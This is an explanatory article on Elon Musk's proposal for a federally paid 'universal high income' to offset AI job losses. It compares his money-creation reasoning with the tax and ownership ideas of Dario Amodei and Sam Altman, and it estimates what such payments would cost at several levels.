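# Who would pay for Elon Musk's universal high income, and how the idea compares with his DOGE cuts

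## What has Musk proposed?

Universal high income is Elon Musk's name for a government payment to everyone, large enough for a comfortable life, in an economy where artificial intelligence (AI) and robots do most of the work. Musk is the richest person in the world and the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and of SpaceX, a rocket company that now also develops AI. He had used the phrase since 2023, mostly as a forecast. On April 17, 2026, he recommended the payment to the US government in a two-sentence post on X, the social network he owns, and pinned the post to the top of his account, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*.

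Musk called "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. He then addressed the objection that so much new spending would push up prices. He wrote that AI and robotics will produce goods and services "far in excess of the increase in the money ...", so there will be no inflation. Neither claim depends on the other, since checks could be the right response to unemployment even if they caused some inflation, and AI could raise output even if the government sent no checks.

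Musk did not say how much the payments would be, who would qualify, when they would start, what law would authorize them or where the money would come from, though his mention of a growing money supply suggests that he already had newly created money in mind. The post drew more than 32 million views within hours, and The Washington Times (2026) found the replies largely skeptical. The objections it highlighted had little to do with cost. The conservative commentator Justin Haskins warned that the plan would expand federal power over ordinary Americans, and another critic feared that a government could withhold the payments for political reasons.

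### Basic income and high income

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment from the state to every person, set near the cost of basic needs. Recipients do not have to work or look for work. Unlike many welfare benefits, a UBI is not means-tested, so people receive it whatever their income or savings. An American who earns more than a set limit loses food stamps, for example, but would keep a basic income.

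*Why Free Money for Everyone Is Silicon Valley's Next Big Idea* (Dillow and Rainwater, 2017) traces the idea to Thomas More's *Utopia* of 1516 and Thomas Paine's *Agrarian Justice* of 1797. In the 20th century, the conservative economists Milton Friedman and Friedrich Hayek supported it because they thought it more efficient than a sprawling welfare bureaucracy, while Martin Luther King Jr. supported a minimum income on moral grounds. Technology executives took up the idea in the 2010s as a remedy for automation. In 2017, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator and now runs OpenAI, was paying about 50 households in Oakland up to $1,500 a month to see what they would do with the money.

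A universal high income would be larger than a basic one, but Musk has not explained any other difference. Fortune (2026) described his version as money that individuals receive unconditionally, usually from the government, and noted that he had said little else about it.

### From forecast to proposal

Musk talked about a universal basic income years before he talked about a universal high income. In November 2016 he told CNBC there was "a pretty good chance" that automation would lead to a basic income, Dillow and Rainwater recount. Three months later, at a conference of government leaders in Dubai, he said more firmly, "Ultimately we are going to have to have a universal basic income," according to the organizer's account, *Elon Musk warns global governments about the future* (World Government Summit, 2017).

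Musk said his predictions were things he thought probable, "not things I wish will happen", in a passage printed in full by the Basic Income Earth Network, an association that follows the subject (BIEN, 2017). He expected robots to do more and more jobs better than people, output to be extremely high, and almost everything to become very cheap. He worried about how people without work would find meaning in their lives, which he called a much harder problem. He did not say who would pay for the income.

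Musk introduced the word "high" in November 2023, in a London conversation with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. *Elon Musk says AI will create a future* (Taylor, 2023) quotes him as saying, "We won’t have universal basic income, we’ll have universal high income." He called it a kind of equalizer, because everyone would have access to the technology. *Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance* (Kanchwala, 2026) points out that he did not explain how the two incomes differ. In the remarks that Taylor quotes, Musk also doesn't mention the government, and the high income sounds like something that cheap and capable machines bring about by themselves.

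*Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes a later prediction by Musk that work will be optional in less than 20 years, perhaps in 10 or 15, and that nobody will need to save because there will be no poverty. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Musk called AI and robotics the only way to give everyone a very high standard of living. The April post added that the federal government would issue the income as checks.

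### The interview with The Economist

Musk gave his fullest account in July 2026 to Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, at a Tesla factory in Texas. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he defines an economy as the production of goods and the provision of services. He says AI will very soon do anything that a person does at a computer or on a phone, and do it better, and that humanoid robots will then carry that intelligence into physical work. With enough of both, he said, you have a "quasi-infinite economy", and work becomes optional, like growing vegetables at home when the store sells better ones. On this reasoning, producing enough is no longer the difficulty, but people without wages still need a way to obtain what the machines make, and a government check would give them one.

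Minton Beddoes asked Musk what people would live on, and whether the answer was massive redistribution from people like him or much higher taxes on capital. Musk replied that the Treasury "should just simply issue people checks". She asked where the revenue would come from and warned of inflation. He answered that the government can create the money as an entry in a database, and that prices will fall if output grows faster than the money supply. This expands on the second claim in the April post, and Musk proposed no other way to fund the checks during the interview.

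Musk was vaguer about taxes. When Minton Beddoes asked whether he should pay more to fund transfer programs, he pointed to the record sum he had already paid, guessed that he would pay "many trillions in tax" and said he was fine with that. He did not connect this money to the checks, and he expected taxation to lose much of its relevance along with money itself. He would also need a far larger fortune to pay that much. *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, The Economist's article on the conversation, notes that he had become the world's first trillionaire only briefly, the month before. The article also says Musk suggested that a high income may require large-scale redistribution of wealth, but in the recording Minton Beddoes raised redistribution and Musk responded by talking about the checks.

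How long the payments would last is unclear. BIEN (2026) presents them as a long-term plan, not a stopgap. But Musk told The Economist that "money won't matter in 2036", when he expects machines to supply more than anyone could consume, and the checks would then be of little use. He conceded that people will need money "between now and then" and that the road will be bumpy. If he is right, the checks matter most in the next ten years, before the abundance that is supposed to keep prices down has fully arrived.

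Musk also doesn't say in the interview how much a "high" income would be. The closest he comes is a prediction about living standards, that "anyone can have anything they can think of".

### The White House remarks

Musk returned to the subject on September 29, 2026, outside the West Wing with President Donald Trump, after a lunch for technology executives. Kanchwala quotes him as saying that by far the most likely outcome was an "age of abundance" with a universal high income, not just a basic one. He promised everyone in the world better medical care than anyone present could get. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*, a reporter called back, "Not if they haven’t got a job." Musk replied that jobs had always changed. He said whole buildings of people used to calculate bank interest by hand, and nobody wanted that work back.

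Kanchwala reports that he predicted roles would evolve instead of disappearing en masse, and that he cited Trump as saying unemployment had not risen. Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, likewise reports that he argued AI will increase the demand for human labor.

This fits poorly with the April post, where unemployment was the only reason he gave for the checks. It is also milder than what Musk had told The Economist in July, when he used the same example of the bank clerks but added that the pace of change is now radically faster and that AI will be able to do any job better than a person. The statements are compatible if jobs change for some years and only then become optional, though Musk has not described that sequence. The difference matters for funding because a country where most people still earn wages needs the checks less and has more wages to tax.

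### Who would receive the checks?

Reports of the April post differ on who would receive the money. The Washington Times described direct payments to Americans who lose their work to AI, while Fox Business described payments to citizens. eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* described recurring checks to every citizen, and Semafor described an income for everyone.

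Musk's wording suggests that everyone would receive the income, not only people who lose their jobs to AI. He calls it universal, and in July he said that the Treasury should send checks to "people". He gives unemployment as the reason for the program, but he has not said that recipients must be unemployed. Limiting the payments to people who lost their jobs to AI would make the program a kind of unemployment insurance. It would be awkward to run, because officials would have to decide in each case whether the applicant had lost the job because of AI, a recession or a bad manager.

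The word "universal" does not settle whether children or noncitizen residents would qualify, and these choices would change the number of recipients by tens of millions. In the Economist interview, Musk complained that European welfare states attract migrants by offering substantial benefits to anyone who comes. That suggests he would not want newcomers to qualify for an American high income, but he has not applied the point to his own proposal.

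### Where federal money comes from

The US government pays for its spending mainly with taxes and borrowing. Most of the tax revenue comes from the individual income tax and from payroll taxes, which workers and employers pay on wages. Corporate income tax and tariffs, which are taxes on imports, bring in much less. When the government spends more in a year than it takes in, it runs a deficit, which the Treasury covers by selling bonds that it must later repay with interest. The debt is what the government still owes from past borrowing. Creating new money is a third possibility, but that power lies mainly with the Federal Reserve, the central bank, and not with the Treasury, which would write the checks under Musk's plan.

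In fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30, the government took in $5.40 trillion and spent $7.40 trillion, both records, according to Treasury figures in BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). The $1.99 trillion deficit was the largest in five years. Servicing the debt cost $1.36 trillion, more than any other item except Social Security (the public pension system) and the combined cost of the health programs Medicare and Medicaid. Total debt passed $40 trillion during the summer.

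Rainey (2026), in *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year*, reports an estimated deficit of $409 billion for October, $125 billion more than in October 2025. The government has no surplus to hand out, so checks of any size would need new revenue, more borrowing, newly created money or cuts elsewhere.

Musk earlier sought to cut government spending as the first leader of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump created by executive order in January 2025. He told The Economist that he wanted to do something about the deficit. He later called DOGE's efforts only "somewhat successful" (Barrow, 2025, *Elon Musk admits DOGE was only ‘somewhat successful’*).

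### Has a bill or an official plan followed?

The Treasury may pay out money only under a law that Congress has passed, so a program of checks would need a bill, and Musk has not offered one. In *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington*, Barrington (2026) found no dollar amount, eligibility rules, funding mechanism, timetable or legislative proposal in the July interview. Writing on September 22, Barrington called the idea an economic thought experiment, not current US policy.

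In February 2025 Trump said that his administration was considering a much smaller scheme, the DOGE dividend, which would have paid a fifth of DOGE's savings to Americans. It never became law. In September 2026 Musk stood beside Trump and promised a high income for all, but the policy that Trump signed that day was about what the federal government should call artificial intelligence. The new name was "superintelligence". By November Congress faced a December 11 deadline to fund the government. Maya MacGuineas, who leads the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns for smaller deficits, was urging Congress to avoid any new deficit spending.

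## Have AI leaders said who would pay?

Musk has not named anyone who would pay for the checks, but other AI leaders have said more. In May 2026 The Washington Post reported that technology leaders were backing generous public benefits while leaving open how to fund them. The article's headline is taken from a news aggregator's entry, AInauten's *Tech elites tout ‘universal high income.’ Just don’t ask them who’s paying*, and quotations from the article are taken from long excerpts in a post on a technology discussion site, Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income*.

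The headline describes Musk fairly but is less fair to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who has suggested taxes on companies and on investment profits. Sam Altman of OpenAI is in between. He now wants the public to own part of what AI creates, but he has left open in his recent remarks who would give it up.

### The Washington Post's case

Jesse Rothstein, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a former chief economist at the Labor Department, told the Post that the only way to pay for a UBI is "to massively tax those enormously rich people who own the UBI machines". He called it "a nice surprise" to hear Musk advocating for that. Musk has not advocated any such tax, but Rothstein seems to mean that anyone who calls for the payments is in effect calling for the tax.

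If machines take over most work, wages shrink, and so do the taxes on them that now supply much of federal revenue. The money that used to go to workers goes to whoever owns the machines. A government that wants to pay everyone a large income then has to collect it from those owners, because nobody else has much left to tax. A 2019 study that Rothstein co-wrote found that even $12,000 a year for every adult "would require nearly doubling federal tax revenues".

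Rothstein goes too far in calling this the only way, since Musk wants the government to create the money and Altman wants the public to hold a share in AI. But both alternatives can leave the owners with less. If a company issues new shares to the public, its existing shareholders own less of it. If the government creates money, the people who receive it buy goods that others would have bought, unless output grows as fast as Musk expects.

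Even if taxing the owners would work, they may not accept it. The Post reported doubts that technology billionaires would support redistribution on this scale after decades of resisting regulation, unions and higher taxes. Semafor's *Progressives skeptical of tech billionaires’ UBI support* (2026) had reported the same doubts in April among progressives in the House of Representatives, who questioned whether Musk and Altman were sincere.

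Musk's political spending gives the doubters some support. Chapman (2026), in *Musk pledges to give a share of his SpaceX company*, reports that Musk gave more than $276 million between July and mid-October to help Republicans keep their majorities in Congress, and Republicans generally oppose higher taxes on capital. But donors back a party for many reasons, so his donations don't establish what he thinks about this tax.

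Scott Santens advocates a basic income and runs a nonprofit called the Income to Support All Foundation, but he told the Post that he thought Musk's April statement was "a marketing tactic". Santens thinks Musk is promising people that they will still have money in order to head off their anger at companies whose products may put them out of work.

AI leaders have reason to worry about public anger. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) describes the people floating these ideas as keenly aware that the politics of extreme wealth could turn dangerous. In an October poll that Chapman cites, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But people can sincerely believe in a policy that also suits their business, and Musk was already predicting a basic income in 2016, when he was selling much less AI. The best evidence for Santens's charge is that Musk committed himself to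 nothing in the April statement.

### What the leaders propose

| Leader | Benefit | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (Tesla, SpaceX) | Federal checks for everyone, large enough for a comfortable life | Nobody named; the government would create the money |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Income support, such as a UBI, if AI causes large and lasting job losses | "Relevant companies", or investors through a higher capital gains tax |
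| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | An ownership share in what AI creates | Left open in his recent remarks; OpenAI's proposals include taxes on AI-driven returns and automated labor |

Musk would probably reject the question, since he expects output to grow faster than the money supply. Who pays would then matter much less, but if he is wrong, everyone who buys anything would pay through higher prices.

Other technology leaders have supported basic income in ways that barely address how to fund it. Rajan (2026), in *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*, recalls that Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told Harvard graduates in 2017 that the country should explore the idea, and that Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, gave $3 million to city programs. Dorsey used his own money, but $3 million divided among all Americans is about a penny each. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*, reports that the investor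 Vinod Khosla has proposed a tax cut instead of a check, with no federal income tax for people who earn less than $100,000.

### Amodei and taxes on AI wealth

The Post quoted a line from Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he wrote that eventually "our current economic setup will no longer make sense". In the longer passage on societas.online, he then calls for a broad conversation about how to organize the economy but does not mention taxes. The Post's headline would fit him too if he had written nothing else.

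Amodei had become more specific by January 2026, four months before the Post's article. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he expects AI to create enormous wealth while leaving many people with badly paid jobs or none. He calls progressive taxation, which taxes richer people at higher rates, the natural response. He writes that the tax could be general or aimed at AI companies.

Amodei thinks that inequality on the scale he predicts would justify such a tax on moral grounds. He also appeals to billionaires' self-interest, warning that if they don't support a good version of the tax, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". Elsewhere in the essay he criticizes "poorly designed wealth taxes", but he doesn't say what a well-designed tax would look like.

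Amodei expects the money to be in AI-related businesses and personal fortunes. John D. Rockefeller, the richest American industrialist of the late 19th century, had a fortune worth about 2% of the country's annual output. Amodei puts the equivalent today at $600 billion, and in January Musk already had about $700 billion. Amodei can imagine AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps the businesses that build on AI taking in about $3 trillion a year and reaching a value of about $30 trillion, with personal fortunes well into the trillions. In that world, he writes, today's debates about tax policy "simply won't apply".

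Amodei suggested specific taxes in June, a few weeks after the Post's article. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* begins with measures to keep people in work. The government would collect better data on job losses and offer wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. It would also give tax breaks to employers who avoid layoffs, and grants for training. Amodei would go further only if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor on a large scale. A "significant fraction of the labor force" would then probably need long-term income support.

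A UBI is one form this support could take. Amodei writes that the government could finance it through taxes on "relevant companies" or by raising the capital gains tax, which people pay on profits from selling shares or other assets. He also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give people investments of their own. The economic policy framework that Anthropic published with the essay includes these accounts and an expanded safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

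Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reported that Amodei had called on governments to tax AI companies to fund a basic income. Amodei is more tentative in the essay, where he says such taxes *could* finance a basic income if job losses turn out to be large and lasting. He gives no tax rate or payment amount.

He also does not define a "relevant" company. The word might cover only companies that develop AI, or also chipmakers and every business that replaces workers with software. The definition matters because AI developers alone may not earn enough. All of the $3 trillion in revenue that Amodei imagines would cover about 40% of what the government spent in fiscal year 2026. Companies pay their costs out of revenue, so the profits left to tax would be much smaller.

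Amodei and Musk both expect AI to make the economy grow very fast. Musk concludes that the government can hand out new money without raising taxes, while Amodei concludes that taxes will do less harm. Governments usually hesitate to tax investors heavily because they fear slowing growth, and Amodei thinks that fear is generally correct in normal times. But he expects robust growth if AI can do most intellectual work and also speeds up its own improvement. With the economy growing by 10% to 20% a year, he writes, "innovation is not the thing to worry about", and he thinks the hard part will then be sharing the gains.

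This argument depends on the growth forecast. If AI adds only one or two percentage points to growth, a heavy tax on the companies that build it could still reduce investment considerably, and the old trade-off would return.

Amodei is suggesting taxes on AI companies, which his own company, Anthropic, would presumably have to pay. He and his co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Both facts make him more believable than someone who wants other people to pay. Still, he risks little by endorsing a tax with no rate, and his support will face a harder test when Congress considers a bill that specifies one.

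### Altman's move from cash to ownership

Altman used to be the best-known supporter of cash payments among AI executives. He spent $14 million on a basic income study, according to Hamilton (2026), in *Musk’s ‘universal high income’ serves tech oligarchs more than workers*. Hamilton wrote on May 2, 2026, that Altman had said that week he had changed his mind about the concept.

Altman explained the change to the podcaster Theo Von, in an interview that Rajan quotes. He said he "used to be really excited about things like UBI" but would now want people to have an ownership share in whatever AI creates, so that they would feel they were taking part in something that becomes more valuable over time. He called this universal basic wealth, then decided that he did not like "basic" either. The Post reported that he had embraced "collective ownership" of aspects of AI, and quoted him as saying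 that "everybody's got to participate in the upside".

He has not always distinguished between the two ideas. In late April, Semafor still described him as voicing some support for UBI proposals, or for a "Universal Basic Compute" plan that would give Americans a share of AI's productivity. "Compute" means the computing power that AI runs on.

A good argument for ownership is that a share in a successful company gains value as the company does, while a check stays the same size unless Congress raises it. If AI makes its owners extremely rich, a public that holds shares gets richer too, without having to ask for more each year. But shares can also fall. Chapman reports that by mid-October SpaceX stock was 35.3% below the peak it reached soon after the company went public in June. A family that had to sell shares then to pay the rent would have received about a third less for them than at the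 peak. A company can also grow for years without paying its shareholders anything.

Altman's remarks leave open who would provide the public's share. The government could require companies to hand over stock, in which case their current shareholders would pay, or it could buy the stock with tax money. OpenAI's April 2026 policy proposals are more specific than Altman was in these interviews. According to Axios, they combine a public wealth fund with taxes on AI-driven returns and automated labor.

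### Gifts of company shares

In October 2026 Anthropic and Musk each promised to give some shares away. President Trump had already spoken in June of "giving back something to the public" and predicted that this would make the public very rich, according to Fortune (2026). In July a Nobel Prize-winning economist challenged Musk to give away his whole fortune by 2036, and Musk replied, "I am actually going to do something along these lines" (Lake, 2026, *A Nobel economist challenged Elon Musk to donate his entire $1T fortune*).

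Anthropic was the first to act. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on October 18, it commits 5% of its shares to a new fund if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Anthropic names AI's effect on jobs as one problem the fund could address, and says "bolder approaches may be needed" than the $200 million it had already committed to studying and addressing that problem.

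Anthropic says it might explore using the fund for large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to "specific populations". The fund is not a plan for a universal income. Anthropic will own it outright, so the company will decide who benefits.

Musk replied on X, "I recommend giving the shares directly to the public." The next day he pledged to give one share of SpaceX to "every kid in America" in 2027 and said it would be the first of many. He did not explain how he would do it. Chapman puts the cost at about $10.66 billion, based on about 73 million children in the country and a share price of $146.03. Goswami (2026), in *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children*, gives a slightly higher figure and says it is about 1% of Musk's SpaceX holdings.

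With this pledge, Musk named himself as the payer of a universal benefit, at least for children. But he made it separately from the checks, and each child would get about $146, once. If the pledge is about 1% of his SpaceX stake, the whole stake would provide roughly 100 shares per child, worth about $14,600 at the same price. The price would probably fall if millions of families sold at the same time. He could also give the stake away only once, while a universal high income would have to be paid every year, to adults as well as children.

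Gabriel Zucman, a Berkeley economist who studies taxes on the very rich, objects to relying on gifts. In Common Dreams' *Top Economist Says Elon Musk Needs to 'Pay More Taxes'* (2026), he says that Americans do not need "grand promises of generosity" from billionaires, who should pay their fair share. A donor can choose the amount and the recipients and can stop giving, whereas the government can rely on a tax as long as the law stays in force and the taxpayers have the money.

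### Will so many people need the money?

Jay Richards of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, doubts that AI will leave people without work. In a commentary that the Post cited, he argues that "the new AI prophets of doom" conclude there will be no jobs in the future because they cannot imagine what those jobs would be.

History supports Richards, as Amodei acknowledges in his January essay. About 250 years ago, 90% of Americans lived on farms. Machines first made farm workers more productive, which raised their wages. Even a machine that does 90% of a job can leave the worker better off, because the worker can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. When machines took over nearly all the work, people moved to factories and later to offices.

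Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" the same thing happening with AI. AI is improving much faster than earlier technologies did, which gives people less time to adapt, and it covers a far wider range of mental work. A farmhand could learn a factory job that no machine could yet do, but AI may be able to do the new jobs as well as the old ones. Developers also often fix AI's weaknesses within months, removing work that people would otherwise do. He also fears that AI will first overtake less able workers, who could not solve the problem by retraining.

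A standard reply from economics is that people would still have work even if AI did everything better, because each side would specialize in what it does *relatively* well, as countries do when they trade. Amodei answers that if AI is thousands of times more productive than a person, the small costs of arranging a trade with a human could outweigh the benefit. People might still find work, but their wages could be very low.

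The evidence so far does not settle the dispute. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reviews several studies. One found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Researchers in Denmark found a similar decline there, but it had little to do with which companies had adopted AI. Another study found that the overall mix of occupations was broadly stable.

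Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues also asked about 560 people what they expected, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. The sample included 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy groups, and 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Most of the rest were members of the public.

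The researchers described a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, the economists expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall only from 62% to 55% by 2050. Across the expert groups, AI accounted for about half of the expected decline, or around 10 million jobs. The economists forecast growth of 3.5% a year in this scenario, which is fast for a rich country but far below the 10% to 20% at which Amodei would stop worrying about innovation.

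Survey respondents also predicted how six policies would affect economic output and the number of people in the labor force, and said whether they supported each one. Among the economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, 37.4% supported a UBI, and 13.7% supported a job guarantee, under which the government offers work to anyone who wants it. The general public supported both retraining and the broader programs.

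The Post concluded that economists broadly prefer other solutions to redistribution. That is a fair summary, though more than a third of them supported a UBI. The percentages are rough because the sample was only 69 economists, and they answered before the AI advances of the past nine months. Their preference makes sense if they expect most people to keep working, since a program for 10 million people costs much less than one for everybody.

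Retraining has a decent record, too. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 study of a federal program for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. The program shortened unemployment by more than three months on average and raised participants' total earnings by over $18,000. Some companies will also pay for training. Meta announced in late April that it would train thousands of Americans for free as fiber technicians, for projects that include data centers. But workers who lost their jobs to trade had plenty of other jobs to move into, and Amodei argues that workers displaced by AI may not.

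If Amodei is right, more people will need the money and fewer will be able to contribute, so the owners of AI and other capital will have to pay most of the bill. Even the economists expected that, in the rapid scenario, the richest 10% of households would hold 80% of all wealth by 2050.

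## How much would the payments cost?

Paying every American adult $12,000 a year would cost about $3.2 trillion, or 60% of current federal revenue. A universal high income would cost several times as much. Musk has not named an amount, so the cost can only be estimated for a range of payments. These totals overstate the burden on taxpayers because taxpayers would receive the payment too. They overstate it less as the payments grow and as fewer people earn wages.

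### The 2019 estimate

In *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries* (2019), Jesse Rothstein, the economist who spoke to the Post, and his Berkeley colleague Hilary Hoynes estimated the cost of paying every adult resident $12,000 a year, whatever their income. For 252.1 million adults, the total was $3.025 trillion a year. The payment would have brought an adult under 65 who lived alone nearly to the poverty line, then $12,752. A married couple would have ended up somewhat above the line and a single parent below it, since children received nothing.

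By their figures, the UBI would have cost 1.7 times as much as Social Security retirement benefits, Medicare and Medicaid combined (about $1.74 trillion). It would have equaled about 75% of federal spending in 2017, so paying for it without cuts elsewhere would have meant nearly doubling tax revenue.

Hoynes and Rothstein also estimated the cost of two cheaper versions. Leaving out people aged 65 and over cut the cost to $2.4 trillion, and paying only adults with below-median incomes cut it to $1.5 trillion. Even the $1.5 trillion version cost more than two and a half times as much as the safety net, excluding health insurance and Social Security retirement benefits.

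These figures are now about a decade old. The country has roughly 270 million adults today, so paying each of them the same $12,000 would cost $3.24 trillion. Federal spending has grown much faster than the population. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2025) put it at $7.01 trillion in fiscal 2025. The UBI would equal 44% of the $7.4 trillion the government spent in fiscal 2026, and revenue would have to rise by 60% to cover it. It would still cost more than Social Security and Medicare combined. Harring (2026), in *U.S. budget deficit swells to almost $2 trillion for fiscal 2026*, reports nearly $1.7 trillion for Social Security and almost $1.1 trillion for Medicare.

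The burden looks lighter than in 2019 partly because $12,000 buys less. By 2024 the poverty line for a person living alone was about $16,000. Paying that much to 270 million adults would cost $4.3 trillion, and revenue would have to rise by 80%, so "nearly doubling" is still roughly right for a payment that reaches the poverty line.

### The cost at three payment levels

Gross cost is the payment multiplied by the number of people who receive it. The lowest payment in the table is Hoynes and Rothstein's $12,000 a year. The middle one is $3,000 a month, or $36,000 a year, which Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE Foundation, used as an example. The highest is roughly the median pay of full-time workers in 2025, which was about $1,200 a week, or $62,400 a year.

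Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything the country produces in a year. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026) puts federal spending at 22.9% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32.3 trillion.

| Payment per adult | Calculation | Gross cost per year | Share of GDP | Compared with federal spending in fiscal 2026 |
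|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | 270 million × $12,000 | $3.2 trillion | 10% | 44% |
| $36,000 | 270 million × $36,000 | $9.7 trillion | 30% | 131% |
| $62,400 | 270 million × $62,400 | $16.8 trillion | 52% | 228% |

Musk's promise of a comfortable life suggests at least the middle level, which would cost more than the entire federal budget of $7.4 trillion. If the government spent that whole budget on checks and stopped doing everything else, including running the armed forces and paying interest on its debt, each adult would get about $27,400.

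If the government borrowed the money for even the lowest payment, the deficit would be about $5.2 trillion every year. The largest deficit in CBO's figures for recent years is $3.1 trillion, in 2020, during the pandemic.

The table leaves out children. Half-size payments for the country's 73 million children would add about $0.4 trillion at the lowest level and $1.3 trillion at the middle one.

### Why gross cost overstates the burden

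Suppose a country has three households and pays each of them $10,000. The gross cost is $30,000, and a 20% tax on their incomes covers it.

| Income before the program | Payment | Tax at 20% | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10,000 | $0 | +$10,000 |
| $30,000 | $10,000 | $6,000 | +$4,000 |
| $120,000 | $10,000 | $24,000 | −$14,000 |

The richest household loses $14,000, and the other two gain $14,000 between them. This $14,000 is the net cost, which is less than half of the gross cost. The households pay the remaining $16,000 in tax and get it back as part of their own checks.

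The government could reach the same result by sending $10,000 to the first household and $4,000 to the second, and taxing the third $14,000. Economists call this a negative income tax. Hoynes and Rothstein point out that it is equivalent in accounting terms to a UBI with a flat tax. The program would look half as big in the budget, though each household would end up with the same amount as under the UBI.

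Gross cost still matters because it determines the tax rate. The middle household comes out ahead, but it loses 20 cents of every extra dollar it earns, which gives it less reason to work. A flat tax to fund a $36,000 payment would need a rate above 30%, because no tax covers all of GDP. People would owe this on top of their existing taxes.

The payment may also lead people to work less. Hoynes and Rothstein estimate that a $12,000 UBI would reduce hours worked by 1.6% to 3.3%, not counting the effect of the taxes that pay for it. If the effect grew in proportion to the payment, $36,000 would reduce hours by about 5% to 10%, but they warn that people may respond differently to a payment large enough to live on. Supporters who expect AI to take over most jobs may not mind if people work less, but until that happens, the government would have less wage income to tax.

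### Widerquist's case for net cost

A universal basic income just large enough to end official poverty would cost 2.67% of GDP, according to a study by Karl Widerquist, who has argued for basic income for decades, and Jack Rossbach of Georgetown University in Qatar. Half a century ago, it would have cost more than 9% of GDP. Widerquist (2026) cites the study in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, his response to Musk's April post.

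The 2.67% figure is a net cost. Widerquist and Rossbach assumed payments of $16,000 per adult and $8,000 per child, with a gross cost of $4.86 trillion. They also assumed an extra 50% tax on each household's other income until the tax had taken back the whole payment. For a single adult, that happens at $32,000 of other income. About a third of Americans would receive more than they paid in the extra tax, and the net cost would be $784 billion, roughly a sixth of the gross cost.

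The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. When the government gives someone $16,000 and takes $16,000 back, nobody else has to give up anything. Critics who quote only the gross cost make a basic income seem far less affordable than it is.

But the two researchers were estimating the cost of an illustrative plan, and they did not specify who would pay the $784 billion. Their 50% tax would come on top of existing taxes, so a worker near the break-even point could keep very little of an extra dollar earned. Widerquist wants the richest Americans, anywhere from the top 1% to the top fifth, to accept higher taxes, and he faults Musk for not mentioning this.

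### Why a high income is harder to fund

Widerquist considers a universal high income just a good UBI, and writes that 9% of GDP could pay for "a pretty high" one. But the net cost rises faster than the payment. He and Rossbach estimated that paying $24,000 per adult and $12,000 per child would have a net cost of $1.93 trillion, or 6.59% of GDP. That is almost two and a half times the net cost of their main example, for payments 50% larger.

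At the same 50% tax rate, a single adult who receives $24,000 breaks even at an income of $48,000. People who earn between $32,000 and $48,000 become net recipients, and everyone who was already a net recipient gains more. A $36,000 payment raises the break-even point to $72,000, and a $62,400 payment raises it to nearly $125,000, with fewer people left to pay for the rest each time.

Raising the payment from $16,000 to $24,000 added 3.9 percentage points of GDP to the net cost, and every further $8,000 would add at least as much. Widerquist's 9% of GDP would therefore pay for no more than about $29,000 per adult. A $36,000 payment, with half as much for each child, would have a net cost of at least 12% of GDP. That is about $4 trillion today, three-quarters of all federal revenue.

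The government could keep the net cost down by taxing the payments back more quickly, but then people with ordinary jobs would lose even more of each dollar they earn.

AI would raise the net cost further if it replaced wages. In the three-household example, suppose a machine takes over the middle household's work, and its $30,000 income goes to the richest household, which owns the machine. Total income stays the same, so a 20% tax still raises $30,000. But the richest household now pays all of it and gets back $10,000, so the net cost rises from $14,000 to $20,000 even though the payment has not changed.

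Widerquist's low figure for the net cost depends on most people having other income that the government can tax. He does not expect mass unemployment and thinks that low wages and inequality are the bigger problems. Musk, however, expects work to become optional. If hardly anyone except the owners of machines had an income, the net cost would be close to the gross cost.

### What could ending existing benefits pay for?

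A basic income would make some benefits redundant. Hoynes and Rothstein list food stamps, cash welfare and the tax credits for low-paid workers and families with children, and perhaps disability and unemployment insurance. But if the government kept Social Security retirement benefits, Medicare and Medicaid, ending all the other benefits they counted would cover only about a fifth of the cost of a $12,000 basic income.

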